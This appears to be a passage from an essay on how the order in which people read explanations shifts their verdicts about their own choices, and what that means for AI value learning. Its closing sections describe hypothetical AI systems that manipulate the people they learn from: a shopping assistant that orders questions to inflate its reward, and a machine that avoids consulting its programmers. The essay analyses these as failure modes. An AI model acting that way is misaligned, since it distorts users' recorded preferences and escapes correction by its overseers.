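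Johnson and colleagues proposed a memory-based explanation called *query theory*, in which people work out what a mug is worth by asking themselves a series of questions. Owners first think of reasons to keep the mug, then of reasons to take the money, while people without a mug do the reverse. Recalling the first set of reasons makes the second harder to recall, so the first question gets a fuller answer.

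To test the theory, the researchers had participants write down their thoughts as they decided. Owners and non-owners listed different thoughts in different orders, and the lists predicted their prices. But people who valued the mug highly might have thought of more good things about it for that reason, so the researchers had people list their reasons in the order the other group would naturally use. The endowment effect disappeared. In another experiment, changing the order of the questions produced a similar difference in price among people who owned nothing.

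These participants were judging what something was worth to them, and the order of the questions changed their answers even though they supplied all the reasons themselves. The experiments did not involve explanations of a past choice, but the same process could easily affect one. Query theory therefore predicts primacy, meaning that people will tend to favour the explanation they read first. For example, a customer who first reads that she would rather not reward rudeness may recall the seller's sneer and the remark about her shoes. When she then reads the explanation based on her mood, she may find it harder to recall the memory that supports it, that she had been irritable since breakfast.

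### Updating one step at a time

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's *belief-adjustment model*, which they set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), can produce recency instead. They describe a person who holds a current opinion and adjusts it as each new item arrives:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ is the strength of the person's belief after *k* items, from 0 to 1, and *S*ₖ₋₁ is its strength before the latest item, *x*ₖ. The person's own assessment of how strongly that item counts for or against the belief is *s*(*x*ₖ), and they compare this assessment with a reference point, *R*. When people only ask whether an item supports a claim, *R* is 0 and *s*(*x*ₖ) runs from −1 to +1. The weight *w*ₖ, from 0 to 1, determines how much the item changes the strength of the belief.

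The weight depends on the person's current belief, *S*ₖ₋₁. In the simplest version, it is 1 − *S*ₖ₋₁ for a positive item and *S*ₖ₋₁ for a negative one. A negative item therefore weakens a strong belief a lot, while a positive item strengthens it only a little. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

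Suppose a customer is undecided about whether she was right to offer the rude seller less, so *S*₀ is 0.5. She finds the manners account fairly persuasive evidence that she was right (+0.6) and the mood account equally persuasive evidence that she was wrong (−0.6).

| Order | After the first account | After the second account |
|---|---|---|
| Manners, then mood | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
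| Mood, then manners | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

When two accounts are equally strong, the second moves her belief more, because it arrives when her belief has the most room to move back. The two accounts should leave her undecided, but if she stands by any offer for which her belief is above 0.5, their order determines her verdict.

With a positive item of strength *a* and a negative item of strength *b*, the two final beliefs differ by *a* × *b*, here 0.36, regardless of where she started. Two weak accounts with strengths of 0.2 would produce a difference of only 0.04. The model also predicts that order makes no difference if both accounts favour her offer, because each then reduces the remaining distance to 1 by a fixed proportion.

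Experiments have confirmed several of these predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when evidence conflicted, and larger ones when the conflicting items differed more in strength. The effect remained after training intended to help participants. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people learned to classify planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, the plane's route and its identification signal. They stated their belief after seeing both clues and then found out the answer. Order effects persisted despite this practice. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) shows that professional experience is not a reliable protection either. Auditors and people classifying planes judge facts about the world, and their mistakes can come to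 light, but a customer deciding whether she approves of her own offer has no such check.

The model predicts primacy, an advantage for the first account, under other conditions. If people judge a short, simple series only at the end, they tend to form an opinion from the first item and then adjust it once, usually too little, for everything else. In a long series, their attention declines, so later items get less weight. If the customer gave the second account half its normal weight, she would finish at 0.56 with the manners account first and at 0.44 with it second. If she gave the second account 62.5 per cent of its normal weight, the order would make no difference.

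This flexibility helps explain why studies of trials have found both primacy and recency. It also makes the model easy to fit to results after the fact, so a convincing test has to specify the number of items and the way of answering in advance.

### Early leanings and later arguments

In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, the customer's current belief affects how much weight an argument gets, but not how good she thinks it is. But in other experiments, people's assessments of the arguments themselves changed to fit the verdict they were leaning towards.

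Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, gave students an invented lawsuit in which a company called Quest was suing Jack Smith, an investor who had posted a critical message about it on the internet before it collapsed. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether Smith had acted out of spite, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Before they knew anything about the case, the students had rated similar claims as separate questions. They rated the claims again after reading the case and once more after giving a verdict.

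The researchers averaged each student's ratings into a score from −5 (entirely for Smith) to 5 (entirely for Quest). This table gives the difference in average score between students who eventually decided for Quest and those who decided for Smith:

| Students' task while reading | Before reading | After reading | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as a judge, but put off deciding | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
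| Memorise the arguments | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Act as a judge, await more information, or prepare to tell someone else | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Most of the change came before anyone asked for a final verdict. It was about as large among students who were only trying to memorise the case and did not know they would have to decide it. Students who rated the arguments before saying which way they were leaning also changed as much as those who rated them afterwards. So people don't seem to need to commit to a side before they start to adjust their views of the arguments. Although the students split almost evenly between the two sides, around nine in ten were at least moderately confident in their verdicts.

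The table alone doesn't prove that the verdict influenced the ratings, because students could have read the arguments differently and then decided accordingly. But opinions on unrelated points also became correlated. Before reading the case, a student's view of one point barely predicted their view of the others. Afterwards, students who thought Smith's message was well founded also tended to think that the internet resembled a telephone system, although neither claim is evidence for the other. The best causal evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Holyoak and Simon in 1999. When they made one argument more favourable to one side, ratings of all the other arguments moved in the same direction.

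The psychologist J. Edward Russo and others have pursued a separate line of research. As DeKay (2015) explains in *Predecisional Information Distortion*, participants learn about two options one attribute at a time, rating each attribute and reporting which option is ahead before seeing the next. They tend to rate each new attribute in favour of the leading option, even when the attribute is the same for both. For example, people who read that two apartments both had "tasteful, newly renovated interiors" rated this information in favour of the apartment they already preferred.

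An option favoured by the early information gains an advantage that later information may not remove. DeKay reports that changing the order typically moves the share of people choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points, even though everyone eventually sees the same information. Paying people for accuracy did not eliminate the distortion, and it occurred with precise numbers as well as vague descriptions. Doctors choosing between diagnoses were an exception. One study found that later information influenced them more, and another found no order effect. DeKay suggests that the design of those studies may explain this, because they asked one question about the first three pieces of information but two or three about each later piece that pointed the other way.

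Simon's students were judging a dispute between strangers, and the apartment-hunters were consulting their own preferences before making a choice. The process could well continue after a choice. A customer who has read the manners account and begun to think she was right may dismiss the mood account as an excuse she doesn't need, or take her bad temper as further proof of how rude the seller was. But if making the offer had already inclined her to think she was right, the order in which she read the explanations might matter less.

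Russo's results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the belief-adjustment model. His participants gave an answer after every item, which should favour recency in a short series, but early items usually had more influence than later ones. However, his series were longer than two items, and the model allows for primacy in long series. Neither line of research shows what happens when people judge their own past choice after reading only two explanations.

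### Delay, side-by-side display and repeated questions

The mechanisms imply different effects of how a value learner asks for people's verdicts. For example, a week's delay between the explanations and the verdict would make no difference in the belief-adjustment model, because people carry forward only their current belief. If query theory is right and the interference between memories is temporary, the order effect should shrink as the missing reasons become easier to recall. An early leaning should outlast the delay, because it also affects memory. DeKay found that people later misremembered the apartments' features in the direction of their earlier distortions. If people have little access to their reasons in the first place, they should rely more on whichever explanation sounds plausible as the details of the sale fade. A test would also have to allow for ordinary forgetting, which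 gave the side heard first in Miller and Campbell's lawsuit an advantage after a week.

According to the belief-adjustment model, placing both explanations side by side should reduce recency, because people can take in both before adjusting their opinion. It should also weaken the effect of early leanings on the group average, since different people will start with different explanations. But it might not make any one person's verdict less arbitrary. Simon's students could look back at the whole case whenever they gave their answers, yet their judgements of the arguments still shifted to fit the side they came to favour. The layout also wouldn't help a customer who can't observe what lowered her offer, because she could compare the explanations only with each other.

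Repeated questions would separate the mechanisms better. Suppose a machine shows a customer the manners account and then the mood account, and asks whether she stands by her offer. A month later, it shows her the same accounts in the opposite order and asks again. If the accounts are equally persuasive and only one mechanism is at work, she should answer as follows:

| Mechanism | First verdict (manners, then mood) | Second verdict (mood, then manners) |
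|---|---|---|
| First reasons crowd out later ones | Stands by the offer | Doesn't stand by it |
| Step-by-step updating | Doesn't stand by it | Stands by the offer |
| Early leaning that persists | Stands by the offer | Stands by the offer |

People's limited access to their own reasons does not by itself imply that order will have any particular effect. It does suggest that someone may repeat their first answer because they now remember it as their view. Similarly, after a card trick passed off a different face as their original choice, people often picked that face when they chose again.

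An order-consistent respondent would also give the same verdict both times, so repetition alone can't distinguish a settled opinion from an early leaning that has stuck. The machine would have to compare her with customers who read the mood account first. The two groups should stand by their offers equally often if their opinions were already settled, but each would keep favouring the account it read first if an early leaning produced the consistency.

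## Which verdict, if any, shows what the person really prefers?

Suppose Ruth has given the usual pair of answers to Allais's problems, taking the sure $1 million in one and the long shot at $5 million in the other. A machine that will manage her savings asks her on two occasions whether she stands by her answers, and by the second she has forgotten the first. She calls them a mistake when she reads Savage's argument against them before Allais's defence, but stands by them when she reads the defence first. How the machine should manage her savings depends on whether she cares about certainty, and she has told it both that she does and that she doesn't.

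One of her verdicts may be right and the other a product of the order. She may also have had no preference until she was asked, or both verdicts may be reasonable. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have defended each of these positions. Their work concerns people's own choices, but mostly how wording and context affect them, so applying their arguments to order takes an extra step.

### A preference beneath the errors

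Many behavioural economists think that people have consistent preferences that their mistakes conceal. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in their book *Nudge*, want policies to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Roughly, they mean what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. Working out what people would choose under those conditions is called *preference purification*.

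Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this approach but accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When competing energy companies sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to choose the cheapest. We can call this a mistake without knowing anything about their minds, because price is an independent measure.

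No such measure exists for Ruth's choices, but Savage thought that preferences like hers could still be wrong. He described a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, bringing the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. The man then realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car, and concludes that he was about to make an error. Savage believed that his own answers to Allais had been wrong in a similar way. He would presumably say that Ruth is right when she calls her answers a mistake, and that reading the defence first distracts her from seeing it.

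A supporter of Allais could claim the opposite with equal confidence, so we need a way to tell which verdict is the good one. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposes letting the person decide. In *Questions in Decision Theory*, he counts behaviour as rational for someone if they do not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. The analysis should not add new facts, since anyone may regret a decision after learning more. If people want to change their choices once they understand the classical theory, Gilboa thinks economists can reasonably "preach" it to them.

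This test assumes that a person will react to the analysis in one way, but Ruth wants to change her answers after one presentation and keep them after another. On a strict reading, her answers are rational only if no presentation would make her want to change them, so they fail. If she had played safe in both problems, those answers might have failed too, because reading Allais's argument first might have persuaded her to take the long shot, as it apparently persuaded many people in Osnabrück. She would then be irrational whichever answers she gave. On a lenient reading, answers are rational if at least one presentation leaves her content with them, so both sets would pass. The machine therefore cannot use either reading to decide which answers to act on.

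*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) calls a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince her that she is wrong. Ruth can't hope to convince everyone, because economists have disagreed about the Allais pattern for some seventy years. Her choice also fails the weaker, subjective standard, because Savage's argument convinces her when it comes first.

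In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2026) still describes rationality as a kind of robustness. He lists possible weaknesses of this idea, including that it is subjective and that more intelligent people don't always count as more rational. For instance, someone who can't follow an analysis won't feel embarrassed by it.

The best defence of the idea that Ruth has a hidden preference also relies on robustness. She may not have fully absorbed either argument after one reading. If she read both several times, discussed them with friends and slept on them, she might reach a verdict that no longer depended on the order. On this view, that verdict would show her real preference, and the earlier order effect would be a measurement error caused by asking her too early.

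To test this reply, researchers could recruit many people who had given Ruth's answers, show half of them Savage's argument first and the other half Allais's, and let everyone reflect until their verdicts stopped changing. If reflection uncovers a preference that already existed, about the same share of each group should end up standing by their answers. A lasting gap between the groups would count against this idea, because it would mean that the order of the arguments had affected people's final verdicts. Similar shares would be weaker evidence for the idea, since reflection might have created the same new opinion in both groups.

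The closest evidence so far is discouraging but weak. Asking people to reflect did not reduce the order effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's moral dilemmas, but those participants had to wait only 15 seconds before answering.

### No preference until someone asks

Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein argued instead that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In their experiments, people compared two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, so it is hard to say which they really preferred.

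On this account, Ruth forms two different verdicts from the same considerations, and neither shows what she wanted beforehand. She does have values, since she likes money and would hate to lose a guaranteed million. But she has never settled how much extra money would make up for losing the guarantee, and the order of the arguments influences how she settles it.

Infante and colleagues use similar reasoning against preference purification. In one experiment on the endowment effect, students typically valued a coffee mug at $7.12 if they owned it and $3.12 if they didn't. Even if this difference is irrational, we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

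To identify the true value, an economist has to assume that each student could in principle reason without error to a single figure. Infante and colleagues call this imagined reasoner the *inner rational agent*, a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts decisions. They object that nobody has explained how this agent reasons, or why its reasoning should always reach an answer.

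Their main example is Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with the same feelings but perfect attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. This knowledge may still not settle how he should weigh pleasure against health. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. Similarly, a flawless version of Ruth could understand both arguments perfectly and still lean towards the one she read first.

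The objection also applies to a mathematical method of purification that Infante and colleagues examine. The method starts from a theory in which people respond to a probability *p* as if it were a different number, *w*(*p*). The Allais pattern can arise if

*w*(1.00) − *w*(0.99) > *w*(0.11) − *w*(0.10).

The step from a 99 per cent chance to certainty matters more to people than the step from 10 to 11 per cent. The method treats this as an error and replaces each *w*(*p*) with *p*. Both differences then become 0.01, and the pattern disappears. But Ruth has just read that the chance of getting nothing is 1 per cent, and would say so if asked. She chooses as if she had misjudged the probabilities, but that is not evidence that she did.

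Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, argues that for choices like these we can't define a neutral presentation that would show what the person really prefers. He discusses an experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they were hungry when they chose. Hunger draws attention to how filling a snack is. We can't correct for this by giving every attribute equal attention, because there is no right way to count attributes. Health and slimness, for example, could count as one attribute or two.

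Arguments raise the same difficulty. The pain of losing a guaranteed million and the regret that follows could count as one reason for Ruth's answers or as two. A screen that gave every reason equal space would favour one side or the other depending on how its designers counted the reasons.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, denies that it requires an inner rational agent. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one, we can reasonably say, without needing a theory of how her mind works, that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

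Hausman's example is persuasive because the woman's concern, knowledge and regret all favour fruit. Ruth's attitudes, however, conflict with one another. Defining her real preferences as those of a coherent person otherwise as much like her as possible would not settle what they are, because at least two people fit that description. One plays safe in both problems and the other gambles in both, and each differs from Ruth in a single answer.

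### How Savage changed his mind

Savage is probably the best-known person to have corrected this kind of preference by reflection. Dietrich and colleagues reconstructed his reasoning to see whether it supports the search for hidden preferences. They used the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning, in which people start from attitudes they already have and arrive at new ones. On this account, reasoning can add a preference but can't remove one.

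| Step | What happened | Deliberate reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Savage read the gambles as lists of prizes and chances. He preferred the safe option when it was certain, and the risky option in the long-shot problem. | No |
| 2 | He pictured the gambles as numbered tickets and supposed that one of the first eleven would come up. He found that he would then prefer the safe option. | No, although he chose what to picture |
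| 3 | Since the other tickets paid the same either way, he concluded that he preferred the safe option in the long-shot problem too. | Yes |
| 4 | He now had two opposite preferences about the long-shot problem, and the original one disappeared. | No |

Savage only had to find the inference about the tickets convincing when he made it, without relying on a belief that rationality required him to change his preference. Dietrich and colleagues therefore accept that reflection can make someone's preferences consistent with the sure-thing principle.

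They deny that Savage uncovered a preference he had held all along. He knew every prize and probability when he first answered, so he hadn't misunderstood the choice, and nothing suggests a lapse of self-control. He reasoned his way to his new answer, but that alone didn't make it more rational, because the reasoning started from another gut feeling, the one about the first eleven tickets.

The two layouts drew Savage's attention to different comparisons. In the long-shot problem, the list of chances makes it easy to compare a 90 per cent chance of winning nothing with an 89 per cent chance, and these look almost the same. The tickets make it easy to compare a 1 per cent chance of winning nothing with no such chance, which feels like a bigger difference. The price of the car radio seems small next to the price of a car and large by itself. Savage never explained why the second comparison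 is correct in either case. One could equally argue that people exaggerate small differences when they see them in isolation.

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage changed his mind because he approved of thinking in terms of tickets. He had good reason to, since his whole theory describes choices that way. But other people might not approve. Someone could follow the argument as far as the two opposite preferences and then lose the *new* one. Or they might lose the old one but regain it as soon as they saw the list of chances again. Savage himself still felt some attraction to his first answers.

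This may happen to Ruth. Her preference for the long shot fades when Savage's argument comes first, but survives when Allais's does, and then the preference she formed by thinking about the tickets fades instead. She doesn't have to make a mistake in reasoning in either case.

Someone who believes Ruth has a hidden preference could reply that the machine should instead show her both layouts and ask which she wants to guide her decisions. If she always chose the tickets, whichever argument came first, that choice would be more stable than her verdicts and might show which verdict to trust. If her choice also changed with the order, it would not help identify which verdict to trust.

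The idea of constructed preferences has its own difficulty because people are often very consistent. In Johansson and colleagues' experiment, for example, people nearly always picked the same face again when nobody had swapped the photographs. Defenders can reply that people construct preferences mainly when a choice is unfamiliar or their values conflict. But if defenders could always classify a stable choice as familiar and free of conflict, no result would count against their view.

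A fairer test would measure something before people read any arguments, such as how much they give up for guaranteed outcomes in other decisions. If this measure predicted their verdicts on the Allais pattern regardless of which argument they read first, that would be evidence that they had a relevant preference before reading the arguments.

Even if Ruth has no hidden preference, the machine still has to manage her savings. Infante and colleagues accept that a professional who acts for a client may need to *regularise* the client's preferences by fitting them to a consistent model. They compare this to having to record a single home, in a study of unemployment, for someone who has two. The record is useful but doesn't show where the person really lives. A machine could likewise adopt a cautious investment plan for Ruth, as long as it didn't treat the plan as evidence of what she wanted.

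### When framing gives people a reason

Some researchers argue that a choice can reasonably depend on how it is presented, whereas both positions so far treat Ruth's dependence on order as a problem. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice assumes the descriptions convey the same information and the person has a complete set of preferences.

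The first assumption often fails. A doctor can say that a treatment has an 80 per cent survival rate or, equivalently, a 20 per cent mortality rate. But people are more likely to mention mortality when more patients die under a treatment than under the alternatives. A patient who likes the treatment less after hearing about mortality may therefore be drawing a sensible conclusion.

Sher, McKenzie and others found a similar effect with basketball. Some participants read how many shots a player had made, and others read how many he had missed. The first group thought that other players made fewer shots than the second group did. The researchers then gave these estimates to new participants as background information, along with a neutral description of the player. The new participants rated him more highly when the estimates came from the first group. The inferences people drew from the wording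 were therefore enough to reproduce its usual effect.

Order can also convey information if Ruth assumes that the machine puts the stronger argument first. Researchers could test whether such inferences explain the order effect by telling participants that a coin toss decided the order. If the effect remained just as large among people who understood and believed this, the inferences could not explain it.

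The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects even when everyone has the same information. A complicated choice can involve several real reasons, and a frame can draw attention to one of them. For example, Macbeth would rather do his duty to King Duncan than murder him, but would also rather take the throne bravely than back down, even though he knows that murdering the king and taking the throne are the same act. Bermúdez argues that conflicting preferences like these can be rational because they reflect the complexity of the situation.

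Everyday choices can have this structure too. The customer who offered a rude seller less may approve of refusing to reward rudeness but disapprove of taking out her temper on a stranger, and know that her offer did both. An explanation that gives only one of these descriptions leaves out something she cares about.

Pure order effects are harder to defend in this way. Ruth reads both arguments each time, so changing the order gives her no new reason. Bermúdez's examples also involve people who knowingly value the same act differently under two descriptions, whereas Ruth doesn't know that her verdict would have changed. If the machine told her, and she was content to say that it depends on how she looks at it, she would resemble Macbeth. If she felt embarrassed and wanted to make up her mind, she would be rejecting her own dependence on order, which would make it irrational by Gilboa's test.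 In the classic framing experiments, people have tended to back down when someone pointed out that the two descriptions were equivalent.

Questioning Sher and McKenzie's second assumption, that preferences are complete, offers a better defence of order effects. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the person prefers one or values both exactly equally. This is demanding, because someone may think a mug is worth between $5 and $10 without having an exact price in mind. Or they may hold two values without any rule for weighing them against each other, like the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's example who was torn between looking after his mother and fighting the Nazis. When neither option ranks above the other, it is not irrational to choose differently when the options are described differently, as long as the person never picks something clearly worse.

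Sher and McKenzie's reasoning about descriptions also applies to order. If Ruth's values don't settle whether she should protect a guaranteed million, she may reasonably let the order of the arguments settle it, much as she might toss a coin. Either verdict would be permissible, but the machine couldn't infer from it that she ranked one option above the other.

Small changes to the prizes could show whether Ruth's preferences are incomplete. If she values two options exactly equally, adding $1,000 to one should make her prefer it, whichever she sees first. If her preferences are incomplete, the order should still affect her choice until the bonus becomes large. The defence would fail if the order could lead her to choose an option that was worse by her own standards, such as a smaller chance of the same prize.

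Repeated choices raise a further problem, as Sher and McKenzie acknowledge. The mug's owner might sell it for $6 in the morning and buy it back for $9 in the afternoon. Each trade would be permissible by itself, but together they would cost the owner $3.

### Should people's verdicts set the standard?

The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects to setting standards of rationality by asking people what they accept. He thinks the standards should come from an analysis of what decisions are for, which is to achieve people's goals. If they came from surveys, a bias would stop being a bias as soon as most people defended it, and psychologists could no longer use the standards to criticise common intuitions. His objection applies to Gilboa's test, and also to treating Ruth's verdict as proof that the sure-thing principle is right or wrong.

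Savage would probably have agreed. He saw the principle as similar to a rule of logic. Dietrich and colleagues imagine a much larger version of Slovic and Tversky's experiment in which most people still reject the principle. They believe Savage would not have changed his mind, and that he would have been entitled to keep arguing for a principle that others had carefully considered and rejected.

No survey could directly refute Baron's view, but evidence about people's goals could count against a particular standard. If people who followed the sure-thing principle consistently ended up with less of what they cared about, including peace of mind, they would have a reason to abandon it under Baron's approach.

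Applying the standard also requires knowing about the person. Suppose Ruth would bitterly regret losing a guaranteed million, but would hardly mind losing a long shot. Winning nothing would then be worse for her in the first problem than in the second, even though the money is the same. If we count the regret as part of the outcome, her two answers no longer break the principle. An analysis of rational choice can't establish whether she would feel that regret.

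If she wouldn't feel it and the principle is correct, she has to change at least one of her answers. The machine would have to ask her again to find out whether she would rather play safe in both problems or gamble in both.

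## What goes wrong when a value learner relies on these verdicts?

Ruth gave the machine that manages her savings two verdicts, so its designers could at least see that the verdicts conflicted. Designers who collect only one verdict from each person get no such warning. In a hypothetical example, a shopping assistant's customers keep buying a familiar brand of coffee, although most people can't tell it from a cheaper one. The assistant shows them two accounts of this choice. The loyalty account reads, "You like knowing exactly what you will get." The habit account reads, "You stopped comparing coffees long ago, and would be just as happy with the cheaper one." When the loyalty account comes first, 70 per cent of customers accept it and call their choice a real preference, but only 40 per cent do when it comes second.

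If the designers always put the loyalty account first, the assistant's estimate will be about 70 per cent, give or take 9 points after 100 answers and less than 1 point after 10,000. A rival assistant that always puts the habit account first will settle on 40 per cent with a similarly small margin. More answers reduce random error, but they don't reduce the bias from the order, which shifts every batch in the same direction. If each assistant then follows the majority when it shops for new customers, the first will buy the familiar brand and the second the cheaper one.

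Using both orders would reveal the gap without explaining it. Suppose some customers have a firm opinion, some accept whichever account they read first, and others accept whichever they read last. Each of these populations produces exactly 70 and 40 per cent:

| Customers | Mostly firm | Mixed | Mostly led by order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the loyalty account | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Always accept the habit account | 30% | 15% | 0% |
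| Accept whichever comes first | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Accept whichever comes last | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In the first population, 70 per cent of customers have a firm opinion for the assistant to act on, compared with 10 per cent in the last. The same answer is also weaker evidence of firm loyalty in the last population. Someone who reads the loyalty account first and accepts it has a 57 per cent chance of being firmly loyal in the first population (40 out of 70), but only 14 per cent in the last (10 out of 70). There may even be nobody with a firm opinion, and each customer may answer partly at random, with odds that depend on the order.

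### Order as hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study *hidden context*, their term for any information that affects people's answers but doesn't reach the learner, such as who is answering or what day of the week it is. Order isn't one of their examples, and their basic set-up assumes that it makes no difference which option appears first. But order fits their definition whenever it affects people's answers and the system stores those answers without the order in which people read the options.

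They analyse the standard way of learning from comparisons, which AI companies also use to train chatbots. The method gives each option *a* a score *u*(*a*) and assumes that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

exp *u*(*a*) / [exp *u*(*a*) + exp *u*(*b*)].

The learner picks the scores that best fit the answers. It would score loyalty 0.85 above habit if the loyalty account always came first, but 0.41 below it if the habit account always came first.

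Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context affects the answers, this method ranks options by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options, across all the hidden circumstances in the data. With two options, this is a majority vote. If the loyalty account comes first in a share *s* of the questions, then 0.4 + 0.3*s* of the answers will favour loyalty, which is a majority whenever *s* is more than a third. The assistant's conclusion about its customers therefore depends on a decision about screen layout that it may have no record of.

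A third explanation can change the result again. Suppose that, averaged over both orders, 55 per cent of customers prefer the loyalty account to the habit account. The designers then add a third account, that customers buy the brand to collect its reward points. Customers prefer loyalty to points by 60 to 40, and habit to points by 90 to 10. On average, customers now choose habit in 67.5 per cent of its comparisons and loyalty in 57.5 per cent, so the learner ranks habit first. Most customers still prefer the loyalty account to the habit account, and few believe the points account.

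The Borda count also gives little weight to how much an answer matters to the person who gives it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so it learns to leave them out. A minority then miss information they badly need because it would have slightly annoyed the majority. In the coffee example, loyal customers might barely notice a switch to the cheaper brand, while others might struggle to afford the familiar one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option is better on average when the strength of people's preferences matters.

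They also prove that if the hidden influences act like independent random noise of the same kind on every option, the learned ranking will normally match the average strength of preference. A fixed order doesn't meet this condition, because it always helps the same explanation.

Their partial remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a set of chatbot replies in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the learner which quality each rater had judged. The learner's scores showed much more unexplained variation in the combined data than in either half alone, a sign that it was missing information. They also tested it on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The standard method scored the harmful reply higher in 25 per cent of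 these pairs. One version of the new method, which scored each reply by the low end of its range, did so in 13 per cent.

This remedy would be less useful for the coffee question. A learner given only one order has no variation to detect. Even with both orders, 55 per cent support for the loyalty account could mean either a small advantage that is much the same for everyone or a larger one that varies widely, and comparing a single pair of explanations can't show which. Comparisons with other explanations could help, but a wide range of scores would still not show whether customers disagree with each other or each of them wavers.

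### When the machine chooses the questions

So far the designers have chosen the order, and the assistant has had no stake in the answers. That changes if the assistant chooses how to ask and earns a reward for satisfying whatever wants it records. Suppose it earns 3 points for each customer it records as loyal, because the familiar brand is always in stock, but only 1 point for each customer it records as buying out of habit, because good cheap coffee is hard to find. It earns an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 points per customer if it puts the loyalty account first, and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 if it puts the habit account first. It will therefore put the loyalty account first, which it can do without lying to anyone, and its designers might never notice.

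*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists subtler ways a machine could influence people's answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, or use ambiguous or leading questions. It could also pick whichever version of the trolley problem tends to produce a favourable answer, then generalise from that answer.

Sometimes the machine scores highest by not asking what it should do. In Armstrong's deliberately absurd example, a machine gives equal odds to two theories, that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can predict that its programmers would tell it to bake. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, the odds will stay equal, so it will cause three deaths and score half of 3, which is 1.5. It therefore avoids asking. If cakes were easier to produce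 than deaths, it would ask.

Armstrong's solution borrows from probability theory. Someone who reasons well can't expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction, because they would already have moved them. Armstrong requires the same of a machine's beliefs about values, and calls the rule *conservation of expected ethics*. Whatever the machine does, the average of the beliefs it might end up with must equal the belief it has now. The shopping assistant breaks this rule because it can choose the order, and so whether to expect to finish at 70 or 40 per cent. Matching the average is not enough, because a machine that expects to hear "the right thing is whichever is harder" has no reason to favour cakes over deaths but still has a reason to avoid the conversation. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the machine might learn.

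An assistant that understood the order effect could follow the rule. In the mostly firm population, 40 per cent of customers are firmly loyal. If the loyalty account comes first, 70 per cent accept it, and each of them has a 57 per cent chance of being firmly loyal, which averages 40 per cent across all customers. If the habit account comes first, the 40 per cent who still choose loyalty are all firmly loyal, so the average is again 40 per cent. Changing the order therefore can't raise the assistant's average estimate. But this works only if the assistant knows which population it is dealing with, and it can't tell from the totals of 70 and 40 per cent.

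*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) develops the same idea, calling a learning process *uninfluenceable* if background facts about the world entirely determine what the machine learns. Whether a customer is firmly loyal could be such a fact. But if customers have no opinion until someone asks, designers would have to define the fact themselves, perhaps as what a customer would say after reading the accounts in a particular order. The paper also warns that a process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly open to manipulation, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. In extreme cases, a machine might accept a result that is worse by every standard it could end up learning, just to steer its learning in a particular direction.

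Armstrong's other solution is to pay the machine compensation. When it changes from an old goal *u* to a new goal *v*, its score becomes

*v* − E(*v*) + E(*u*).

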